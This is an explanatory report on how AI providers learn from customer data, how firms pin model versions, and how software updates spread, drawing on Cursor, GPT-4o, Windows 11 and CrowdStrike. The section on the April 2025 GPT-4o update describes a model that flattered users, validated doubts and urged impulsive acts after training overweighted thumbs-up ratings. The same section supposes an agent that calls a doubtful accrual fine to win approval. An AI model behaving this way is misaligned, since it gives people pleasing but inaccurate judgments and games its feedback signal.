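When a setting called Privacy Mode is on, neither Cursor nor the outside companies whose models it offers may train on customer data. When it is off, Cursor may store and train on users' code, prompts and actions in the editor, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that an administrator can prevent members from turning it off. Individuals choose a setting when they create an account. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, Martisiute (2026) mentions having allowed training by accident.

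More than half of all users had Privacy Mode on, according to an undated statement by Cursor that a user quotes in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. Privacy Mode may exclude a higher share of professional work, because companies get the setting by default. But even if it ruled out 60 per cent of Tab requests, Cursor would still have at least 10 million in every round.

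Customers who refuse to let their data be used for training can still use models trained partly on other people's data. Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit jointly trained a larger model, Grok 4.5, partly on what Cursor describes as "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including records of how developers work with code and agents. A company with Privacy Mode on can use Grok 4.5 without adding to those records.

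The sale to SpaceX created a different risk for customers. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete, and Moon (2026) puts the price at $60 billion in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. The training terms had not changed when the policy tracker ConductAtlas saved a copy on 9 September. But customers who had agreed to let a small editor company learn from their code were now sharing it with a subsidiary of SpaceX, which develops the Grok models.

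The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a concern that arose shortly before the purchase closed, while Cursor was developing a personal agent called Grok Bot for SpaceX. The investigation doesn't mean that confidential data had reached SpaceX, but if Cursor's own engineers had to check, its customers could hardly have known whether it had.

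### When more data creates a lasting lead

The commercial case for pooling is the data flywheel. A product with more users collects more data, which makes the product better and attracts more users. If this works, the company with the best accounting agent gets the most bookkeeping experience, and its rivals fall further behind each month. Patel expects continual learning to make being ahead more valuable in this way.

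Economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright built a model of this kind of competition. In Hagiu and Wright (2020), *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, two firms compete for customers in every period, and a product's value to a customer is

s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value without any customer data, N is how much customer experience the firm has accumulated, and f(N) is the value that learning from that experience adds. Beyond some amount of experience, f stops rising because the firm has learned everything useful.

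In this model, a newcomer with a better algorithm can overtake a company with an early lead in data. Suppose the established product is worth $10 without data and $14 after all the learning it can do. The newcomer's product starts at $11 but would reach $16 after one period of sales. The newcomer can win customers by selling at $3 below cost in the first period, then earn $2 per customer in every later period. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, those later profits are worth $18 per customer now, well above the $3 subsidy.

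Hagiu and Wright distinguish across-user learning, in which one customer's experience improves the product for everyone, from within-user learning, in which it improves the product only for that customer. These correspond closely to pooled and siloed learning. Google Maps learns mainly across users, since data from every driver's phone helps predict traffic, while a smart thermostat learns mainly within one household.

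Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, but it gives the firm no advantage with new ones. Customers also foresee becoming dependent, so the firm has to offer them a better price. In the model, the same firm wins with either kind of learning, but it earns more when it learns across users. A provider could therefore make money from private agents for 1,000 accounting firms and still prefer to pool what the agents learn.

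A provider is in the strongest position when it combines the two. An accounting firm would find it hard to abandon an agent that knew its books, so it would want to choose the provider whose agent was likely to learn the most from other firms in future. To do that, it would try to guess which provider those firms would choose. A provider that everyone expected to win could then attract customers partly because of that expectation, even if a rival had a slightly better product.

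### The record of earlier flywheels

Many companies have claimed this kind of advantage, often with disappointing results. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of Nest, which made the first smart thermostat. A thermostat needs only a modest amount of data to learn when a household wants heating, so competitors such as ecobee and Honeywell caught up. The paper also discusses Nuance's Dragon speech recognition software, which users once had to train on their own voices, giving them a reason to stay. Developers later used existing databases to train systems that understood new users well enough, and many companies could then offer similar products.

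ICLE, a law and economics institute that is skeptical of treating data as a barrier to competition, finds few studies of data network effects and little evidence for them. Hagiu and Wright, however, offer stronger examples. They credit TikTok's success largely to recommendations based on data that rivals can't easily obtain. They also point to driver-assistance systems, where moderate use might bring accuracy to 90 per cent but getting from 99 to 99.99 per cent takes far more driving. Nearly all the value may lie in that last step, because it determines whether people can trust the car.

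Accounting could resemble driving more than home heating. If an agent handles 90 per cent of invoices correctly, somebody still has to check them all, and the errors probably involve unusual transactions that a single firm rarely sees. Pooling data across firms would help most with these transactions, but the firms that have the most of them may be the least willing to share their data.

Cursor's own results do not yet show a decisive advantage from its data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives these scores for the model it trained with SpaceX and for Anthropic's Fable 5.1:

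| Test | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software engineering) | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 37.6% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 6.7% |

Grok 4.7 was behind on Cursor's own coding benchmark and well ahead on legal work, where records of people writing code should help least. Cursor attributes its improvement over Grok 4.6 to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning. This suggests that the quality of the underlying model, the s in Hagiu and Wright's formula, can matter more than a large store of customer data. The comparison isn't a clean test of the flywheel, though, since Anthropic also has many coding users and may train on some of their sessions.

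### Discounts for sharing and penalties for refusing

A customer that keeps its data private loses very little under Cursor's terms. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms contribute equally to a pool of training data. If one drops out, the pool shrinks by 0.1 per cent, and that firm can still use a model trained on the other 99.9 per cent. Every firm could decide to withhold its data for this reason, even if all of them would be better off with a full pool than with none.

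In August 2026, Patel predicted two things AI companies may do that could change this calculation. They may subsidize customers who allow training, especially on difficult and economically important work, much as Google gives away search. They may also keep their best models from businesses that refuse. Patel expects businesses to see the danger of depending on one provider but to find it hard to turn down an agent that improves with every session.

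In Hagiu and Wright's model, the subsidy makes sense because the provider is paying for what it will learn, as with the newcomer's $3 discount. The penalty is riskier because a provider that withholds its best model gives up revenue and anything those customers might have shared later, and gives a competitor a chance to serve them. In the 2026 dispute over data retention, Anthropic's largest customers won an exemption within 12 weeks while OpenAI was offering an alternative.

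Smaller customers have less bargaining power but can still benefit from competition over privacy. The code editor Zed promises not to train on users' data unless they opt in. When it updated its terms in March 2026, it said that more teams were adopting the product and that their purchasing departments expected certain guarantees. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on for teams, although leaving it off would bring in more data. It may have decided that it valued business customers more than the data from their code.

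Patel also predicts that AI companies will feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models learned mainly from customers, Mythos would have gone four months without outside experience, while a competitor with a slightly worse model could have been catching up. This pressure would encourage faster fleet-wide updates, whatever individual customers decided about their data.

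One AI company has already moved to withhold its models from a business, though not to obtain training data. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and ruled out supplying future models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, citing earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX in AI, so it had a commercial reason to be cautious.

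Businesses have a similar worry about AI companies. A software firm that lets a provider learn from its engineers may be helping to build a product that replaces its own, and a discount on its AI bill would be poor compensation. A restaurant chain has less to fear from an AI company that learns how it schedules shifts, unless what the company learns reaches another chain. Patel's incentives would probably work best on customers whose work is useful for training but doesn't give them an edge over competitors.

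### What companies pay for records of work

Actual sales give some idea of what such incentives might cost. In August 2026, Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' business records, which included about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, documents, audits and financial databases, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). Google paid less than 2 cents per message, even if the messages accounted for the entire price. The next-highest bidder was Mercor, a hiring platform that also supplies data to AI laboratories.

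A judge approved the sale on 17 November, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. By then the flight attendants' union had sued and 121 federal lawmakers had criticized the deal. Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug tests and disciplinary records, and to let an independent assessor check that the rest no longer identified anyone. Spirit had closed in May and had no competitive secrets left, but its former employees still had reasons to object. An accounting firm trying to sell its records could meet similar resistance from its staff and probably its clients.

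Other deals are much smaller. TechSpot describes sales through SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down. Financial News (2026) reports offers made to Wormly, a startup that had agreed in June to sell itself to HubSpot. *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* (Palazzolo) covers heating and air-conditioning firms that are still in business.

| Records | Price | Status | Source |
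|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines' business records | $10 million | Sold to Google | Smalley |
| The same Spirit records | $7.5 million | Mercor's losing bid | Axios |
| Wormly's code and staff messages | Up to $300,000 | Offers | Financial News |
| Data from heating and air-conditioning firms | $150,000 | Payments to working firms | Palazzolo |
| Code, emails and chats from closing startups | $10,000 to $100,000 per company | Nearly 100 sales in a year | TechSpot |

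These prices would mean little to a large bank, but $150,000 might persuade a small accounting firm. Paying that much to each of 1,000 firms would cost $150 million. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that AI companies have made individual data deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a provider could afford to buy data on a good deal of ordinary bookkeeping. According to ITPro, Mercor told reporters that it already licenses operating records from leading companies to AI laboratories, so sellers aren't limited to small or bankrupt firms.

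### Hired experts and simulated offices

A provider can also pay people to demonstrate their work or judge a model's attempts. Palazzolo reports that the data company micro1 approached Robby Hogle, who runs a heating and air-conditioning business in Michigan and had already worked for micro1 on the side. An AI company could likewise hire bookkeepers without asking their employers for ledgers. The bookkeepers would use their skills and general experience but would still have to keep their employers' secrets.

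Developers can make purchased records more useful by building simulated workplaces from them. Gizmodo calls these "reinforcement learning gyms", where agents practice tasks modeled on real work. A simulated accounts department could have invented invoices, missing receipts and simulated colleagues who reply to emails. The provider could run it thousands of times and score each attempt immediately, instead of waiting for a real audit.

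Coding shows how far simulated training can go, because a simulated project can run on the same kind of computer as a real one. Jackson and colleagues write that such training has worked very well for Composer, but that users are much harder to simulate than computers. Old records only partly solve this problem. The founder of x.ai, which made a scheduling agent, once argued that Google had no useful data for such a product, despite all the emails in Gmail, because none of them showed how people negotiate with an AI agent. Similarly, Spirit's archive can show how an airline employee answered a manager, but not how the manager would have responded to something only an agent would write.

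Live use will therefore probably keep some advantage, especially for learning what customers want from an agent. The agent could learn much of the rest of the job from hired bookkeepers and simulated companies. As these substitutes improve, the provider has less need to pay or pressure the 100 firms that keep their books private, and their refusal would do less to hold back the agent it sells to all 1,000.

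## Pinned model versions and the GPT-4o updates

Every API request to a model includes the model's name. A firm that wants its accounting agent to stay the same can use a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, the snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 20 November 2024. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, tells customers that the weights of a generally available version don't change and that security patches don't affect the model's answers.

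The firm can also choose a model name that the provider redirects to newer models. Google's gemini-flash-latest began pointing to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and pointed the name to it the same day, so firms using that name got the new model without changing their software. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before such a switch and recommends that most finished products use a specific stable model instead.

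A model name without a date may still refer to a fixed version. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-5 and claude-opus-4-5-20251101 are the same model, and in 2026 OpenAI's gpt-4 still pointed to a snapshot from June 2023.

### Why firms pin

A firm writes its agent's instructions by trial and error on a particular model, and wording that reliably produces correct invoice totals on one model may fail on the next. Microsoft warns customers that an upgrade can change a model's behavior and disrupt applications built on it. OpenAI suggests sending typical requests to the old and new models and comparing their answers, speed and cost before switching.

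Replacing a model can change the cost of using it even if the price per token stays the same. On 1 December 2026, Google announced that it would replace Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon at the same price per token. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on hard tasks, so the same work may cost more and take longer.

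Pinning also helps with audits. If an auditor asks in March why the agent matched a payment to the wrong invoice in November, the firm can send the same request to the same model. The answer may vary a little, because models usually generate text partly at random, but the firm would learn much less from testing a different model. In some regulated work, a changed model may also need new approval.

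### How long a snapshot lasts

A snapshot normally runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can switch it off, whereas a company can keep an old version of Windows on its own computers for years. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones.

The rules differ considerably between providers. Google has one set for the Gemini API, which any developer can use, and another for Google Cloud's business platform. Amazon changed its rules for models launched on or after 7 September 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers those models, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier ones.

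| Provider | Notice before retirement | Typical lifetime | If the customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialized versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 16 months for GPT-5, over 2 years for GPT-4o | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 to 14 months for the Claude 4 models retired in 2026 | Requests fail |
| Google, Gemini API | 2 to 4 weeks in recent cases | From 2 months to about 17 | Google sends requests to a newer model |
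| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version comes out | 12 to 16 months for early Gemini models | Requests usually fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 18 months, or 12 for some outside suppliers' models | Depends on the customer's upgrade setting |
| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | At least 12 months for models launched before September 2026; now set for each model | Requests fail |

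Microsoft's standard customers can choose to upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, when their current version retires, or never. If they choose never, their agent stops working on the retirement date. Customers who reserve capacity in advance always have to upgrade manually.

Actual notice can be shorter than the policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its last two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. That is half the minimum notice it promises for generally available models. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for each retirement it announced in 2026.

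Google's developer service offers the weakest version pinning. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026 and advertised an introductory price that would last until the end of December. On 8 October, 56 days later, it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so firms that had named an exact version got a different one. Google's business customers had more time, since Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as available for some work on 16 November.

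### The longest delay a pin can buy

Pinning delays an improvement most when the provider releases a much better model just after the firm has adopted the newest snapshot. If the firm then stays until that snapshot retires, it waits almost the snapshot's whole lifetime for the improvement. The table measures each lifetime from the date in the snapshot's name, or from the release date if the name has none. The date for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

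| Snapshot | From | Retirement date | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini API | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
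| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini API | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 months |

The 40-month record probably won't be repeated soon, because newer snapshots have been retired sooner. A firm that pins a leading model today can expect to keep using it for about 12 to 18 months, and perhaps much less on the Gemini API. Some customers can pay for longer access. OpenAI may provide dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS lets customers make private arrangements with a model's developer. Microsoft grants no extensions, but it keeps customers' fine-tuned models running for longer than the originals. A fine-tuned version of the August 2024 GPT-4o can run there until October 2027, almost 38 months after the snapshot's date.

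Even 12 months is far too long for a fleet-wide jump, so pinning supports the objection's premise that updates reach customers at different times. But these periods are the longest a firm can stay pinned. It can usually switch sooner by changing one line of its software, and it would have a strong reason to do so if a competitor's agent had just become much better. The providers' retirement documents don't show how many customers pin or for how long, so nobody can calculate the average delay from them.

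Retirement also pushes customers to switch models at around the same time, because firms pinned to the same snapshot face the same deadline. If 1,000 firms instead had 18-month pins with evenly spread start dates, and all waited until the end, about 56 would switch each month. Pinning can delay a change and also make it larger. When Microsoft retired the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it upgraded standard customers in eight regions to GPT-5.1. Those who had waited for the automatic upgrade skipped more than a year of development in one step.

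### The flattering update of April 2025

People who use the ChatGPT app can choose a model by name, but they can't pin a dated version of it. Willison (2025) notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that by early May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started withdrawing the update on 28 April. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said free users had the earlier version back and paying users would have it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

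ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had changed how the service behaved, and changed it back, within about four days. The change was for the worse, but a useful lesson could have spread as quickly.

It also came partly from pooled learning. OpenAI had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which people tend to give to answers that please them. An agent in Patel's sketch of late 2027 could earn a thumbs up by telling a finance director that a doubtful accrual looks fine.

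### What OpenAI's tests missed

Providers often use a staged rollout, giving an update to a small share of users and widening the release if nothing breaks. OpenAI had tried the April update on a small group first, and those users seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update.

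A trial that measures whether people like the answers is badly suited to finding flattery. It would have worked better for a fault that annoyed users at once, such as slow replies. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded it should test for behavior problems as it would for any safety risk. That would delay some releases, probably by days or weeks.

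Microsoft releases a new model first to customers whose requests it may process anywhere in the world, then to those who keep processing within a zone such as a group of countries, and finally to those who need a single region. Customers of the global service can usually test a replacement model about 90 days before the old one is retired, while those with reserved capacity in a region get about 30 days. Customers with strict rules about where their data goes may therefore receive an improvement months after others, even if they never asked for a delay.

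### What happened to GPT-4o in the API

The April update changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The API's three dated GPT-4o snapshots all came from 2024 and stayed in service long after the update, so a firm that had pinned one would have kept the same model throughout. The API also had an undated model name, chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to the version in ChatGPT, so developers who used it may have received the flattering model for a few days.

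ChatGPT users faced a larger change in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on the 7th and removed GPT-4o from the app. Many users objected, and within days paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again. Feedbagel's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other Older Models from ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI restored the model because of this feedback. OpenAI removed it for good the following February. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI left the API unchanged at that point.

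| Date | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-4o in OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 29 April 2025 | OpenAI rolls out the flattering update and withdraws it | Dated snapshots stay the same |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes the model, then restores it for paying users | No change |
| 13 February 2026 | Final retirement | No change |
| 17 February 2026 | Gone | chatgpt-4o-latest closes |
| 23 October 2026 | Gone | Closing date for the May 2024 snapshot |
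| 14 January 2027 | Gone | Closing date for the August and November 2024 snapshots |

Business customers could therefore keep GPT-4o for 11 months after it left ChatGPT. How long they could keep it also depended on the vendor, since Microsoft had already retired the two older snapshots in March 2026. ChatGPT's users had no contractual right to the old model in August 2025, but OpenAI restored it because enough of them complained. Strong complaints from users attached to a model can apparently keep it available in a consumer service, somewhat as pinning does for businesses.

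### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it promised not to retire either before 9 June 2027. Both became unavailable three days after release, when the company received a US government directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. The directive required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

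Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. McCann reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that the suspension lasted 19 days and that customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to get the models back after Anthropic's own customers.

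Pinning could not have protected a firm that relied on Fable 5, because Anthropic had stopped serving the model, even to requests that gave its exact name. Firms that had stayed on older Claude models kept their access, because the order covered only the two new ones. Pinning an older model helped here only because it kept firms off the newest one.

The models also came back with new safeguards. A provider can change the filters that block certain requests without changing the model's weights, so a firm that pinned Fable 5 in early June and used it again in July could have found that it refused different things. OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules also let them retire a model with less notice over safety, security or compliance problems.

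### Pinning a model that changes every day

Pinning is currently designed for providers that release a finished model every few months. If the shared weights changed every night, the provider could save each night's version and let customers name it by date. Storage wouldn't prevent this, since a year of daily copies of the 67-gigabyte model from the adapter example would take up about 24 terabytes.

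Running all those copies would be much harder. If 1,000 accounting firms were spread across 365 versions, each version would serve about three firms, and the chips holding it would sit mostly idle. The provider would probably offer a few fixed versions instead, perhaps one a month, and charge extra for anything older.

Pinning a version costs less if each firm's learning is stored in an adapter on a shared base model. The firm could freeze its adapter before the year-end audit and return to an earlier one if later learning caused problems. Google Cloud already offers some of what this requires. Since 20 November 2026, customers have been able to continue training their own version of Gemini 3.8 Flash and save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training. They still have to choose the examples and start the training themselves. Even a frozen adapter may not last,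 since OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions when it shuts down their base model.

Testing would have to change too. If a firm needs two weeks to approve a version and the model changes every night, the version it approves is already 14 updates old. The firm could accept this lag and always run the newest version that had passed its tests. A large improvement would then reach it two weeks late, which is a short delay for a fleet-wide jump. Firms that insisted on testing by hand once a year would still fall far behind.

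### Learning that a pin doesn't stop

Pinning a model version fixes its weights but doesn't stop an agent from learning through stored notes. Google Cloud's Memory Bank stores what an agent has learned from its conversations separately from the model. A firm could stay on one version of Gemini for a year while its agent collected notes on the firm's suppliers and the unusual practices of one branch. By the end of the year, the agent might handle invoices quite differently, even though its weights were the same.

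This makes pinning a weaker guarantee of stable behavior. To repeat a decision from November, an auditor would need both the model and the notes the agent had that day. Memory Bank can keep a revision history for this purpose, but only for as long as the customer chooses to retain it.

A provider could use the same route to spread an improvement. If it ran the agents itself, it could add a page of advice on a difficult tax portal to all 1,000 agents' instructions overnight, and firms with pinned models would get the advice too. Meta may already be doing something similar with the shared lessons from its Muse agents. The size of the gain would depend on how much skill agents can acquire from written notes, which is still unsettled. A firm that calls the model from its own software has more control, because it decides what text goes into each request.

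The agent's tools can change as well. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of Antigravity, an agent that writes code and browses the web, and scheduled the old one to shut down 18 days later. The new version had different tools for reading and editing files, so customers who ran those tools on their own machines had to adapt their software. Antigravity was still in preview, when short notice is usual, but firms that buy a complete agent will need to pin the whole product. For the accounting firm, that would mean freezing the notes too, so the agent would have to ask about the same new supplier every morning.

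## Windows upgrades and the CrowdStrike outage

Businesses run Windows on their own PCs, so they can delay an upgrade for much longer than customers of a hosted AI model can. Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 and Windows 11 in October 2021. In the summer of 2026, estimates of the share of Windows PCs still running Windows 10 ranged from about 17 to 30 per cent. This supports the premise that updates reach customers at different times, at least for software that customers install themselves.

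The same PCs can also change quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, though it was available for only 78 minutes. More than 80 per cent of business PCs were still on Windows 10 that summer, so many of the machines that crashed probably belonged to firms that had put off Windows 11 for almost three years.

### The slow move to Windows 11

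Microsoft doesn't publish the number of PCs on each version of Windows (Windows Latest, 2026), so the available figures are outside estimates. StatCounter, a web analytics company, counts page views on more than 1.5 million websites, including those from home PCs. Lansweeper, which sells software that keeps an inventory of an organization's equipment, counts the devices on its customers' networks.

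| Date | Windows 11 (StatCounter) | Windows 10 (StatCounter) | Windows 10 (Lansweeper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 35.6% | 61% | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | – | About 50% |
| October 2025 | Over 55% | 41.7% | Low to mid 40s |
| December 2025 | 50.7% | About 45% | – |
| February 2026 | 72.8% | 26.3% | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | 18.6% |
| July 2026 | 68.9% | About 30% | 16.9% |
| August 2026 | 68.6% | 30.1% | – |

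Three years after Windows 11 came out, Windows 10 still led it by about 25 percentage points, according to StatCounter figures that AleksandarK (2024) reported in *Windows 11 Gains 3% in OS Market Share*. Windows 11 was ahead by October 2025, when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind* (2025).

StatCounter's figures for the following months look odd. Windows Central's *Windows 11 market share jumped double-digits two months in a row* (2026) describes a rise of 22 percentage points in Windows 11's share between December and February. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction* reports a matching fall for Windows 10, which had once held more than 80 per cent. Windows 11's share then fell to 68.93 per cent in July, according to IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026), and 68.6 per cent in August, according to DoNews' *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%*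 (2026).

It is hard to believe that more than a fifth of the world's Windows PCs changed version in two months and that some of them then changed back, so part of the swing is probably measurement error. Windows Central's *Windows 11 has seemingly burst through the wall* (2026) recommends using StatCounter for trends rather than exact percentages. By early October 2026 Windows 11 was above 70 per cent again, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026).

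Lansweeper's figures are steadier and more relevant here because they come from organizations. Libeer (2026), in *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11*, reports that Windows 11 ran on 78.8 per cent of Lansweeper customers' Windows devices in July 2026. The PC maker HP described a less advanced upgrade in May, when it told investors that roughly 30 per cent of its installed base was still on Windows 10.

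*Millions of Windows 10 business devices haven't been updated to Windows 11* (tagletech, 2025) reports figures from ControlUp, which sells software for managing employees' computers. ControlUp found that half of business devices had yet to move to Windows 11 in June 2025, down from over 80 per cent a year earlier. Windows 11 therefore took about 44 months to reach half of these machines. Less than a fifth moved in the first 32 months or so, and about another 30 per cent moved in the next 12.

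### Why firms waited

Old hardware was the most visible obstacle. To upgrade automatically to Windows 11, a PC needs a recent enough processor, enough memory and a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. ITPro's *Windows 11 has fewer users than both Windows 7 and Windows XP* identifies these requirements as a barrier. A company whose PCs didn't meet them had to buy new ones.

But most of the PCs that stayed on Windows 10 could have run Windows 11. ControlUp found that 87 per cent of them were compatible, according to Assistouest, an IT services site. In Lansweeper's July 2026 data, hardware ruled out the upgrade for only 2.8 per cent of the remaining Windows 10 devices. TechRadar's *Millions of Windows 10 business devices haven't been updated to Windows 11* reports that migration was slowest in the Americas, even though most devices there were ready.

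Hardware rarely prevented upgrades in healthcare. In Lansweeper's data, 23.0 per cent of Windows devices in healthcare and pharmaceuticals still ran Windows 10, the highest share of any industry, but only 1.1 per cent of healthcare's Windows 10 machines were unable to upgrade. Hospitals and factories often run Windows on equipment whose maker has certified it with a particular version. They may have to wait for the maker to certify a new version, even if the computer inside can already run it. In technology, telecoms and logistics, where this is less common, about 11 or 12 per cent of devices were still on Windows 10.

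Ordinary offices have a milder form of the same problem. Before upgrading, the IT department has to check that the payroll program, printer software and in-house tools still work, and then schedule the change for every employee. An unnamed specialist quoted in Briefly's *Windows 11 growth slows as millions stick with Windows 10* (2025) called slow change management the main obstacle and blamed bad planning, a lack of resources and the difficulty of coordinating across many sites.

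Large companies upgraded from Windows 10 faster than small ones. The research firm Omdia found that about two-thirds of enterprises had finished upgrading by the October 2025 deadline, according to Libeer. In July 2026, 21.4 per cent of smaller businesses' Windows machines still ran Windows 10, compared with 16.6 per cent at large enterprises. Libeer thinks cost is usually the reason small firms lag. New PCs have also become more expensive, because memory makers have moved production toward chips for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* cites a forecast that prices of PCs, tablets and phones would rise by 10 to 20 per cent through the end of 2026.

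### Paying to stay behind

Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, but the system kept working, and companies could buy security updates for up to three more years. Microsoft's *Cost and coverage* lists the price as $61 per device for the first year, doubling each year. A firm that joins late has to pay for the years it missed, according to ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate*. Covering 1,000 PCs for all three years would cost $427,000. A firm that did this could still be using Windows 10, with security patches, seven years after Windows 11 came out. Consumers can get the updates free until 12 October 2027.

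The deadline still had a large effect, and much of it came late. On Lansweeper's networks, Windows 10 fell from about half of devices in mid-2025 to the low or mid 40s when support ended, then to 18.6 per cent by June 2026. Firms had known the date for years, but they did more of their upgrading in the eight months after it than in the months just before. They may have been responding to insurers and auditors as well as to Microsoft. Libeer writes that cyber insurers now routinely ask about unsupported systems, and that the payment card security standard requires supported ones. Lansweeper sells a product for finding unsupported systems, so it benefits from that message.

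These 44 months are a poor estimate of how long the accounting agent's customers would wait to adopt a better model. Windows 11 let most employees do the same work as before on a slightly different screen, so a company lost little by waiting. A firm would feel more pressure to upgrade if a competitor could suddenly close its books in a day. A provider can also switch off an old hosted model, usually after 12 to 18 months, whereas Microsoft left Windows 10 running. The Windows figures are better evidence that checking and planning can delay an upgrade for years, even when it is available and the firm's machines can run it.

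### The two ways CrowdStrike updated its software

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. It installs a program called a sensor on each machine, and part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Running in the kernel lets the sensor detect and block activity that ordinary programs can't, but an error there can crash the whole computer.

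CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. One was through new versions of the sensor, which it released gradually, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. After general release, customers could choose the latest version or either of the two before it, and could choose differently for different groups of machines. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says customers had "complete control" over this process.

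Between those releases, CrowdStrike sent out small data files, called Rapid Response Content, that specified what patterns of behavior the sensor should look for. It sent these updates 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. They went to all customers at once, so even a bank that kept its sensors two versions behind received the newest files immediately.

The mistake behind the outage began with sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says this version could detect a new category of attack, in which malicious programs misuse the channels that Windows programs use to communicate. The definition for this category listed 21 pieces of information to compare against a pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

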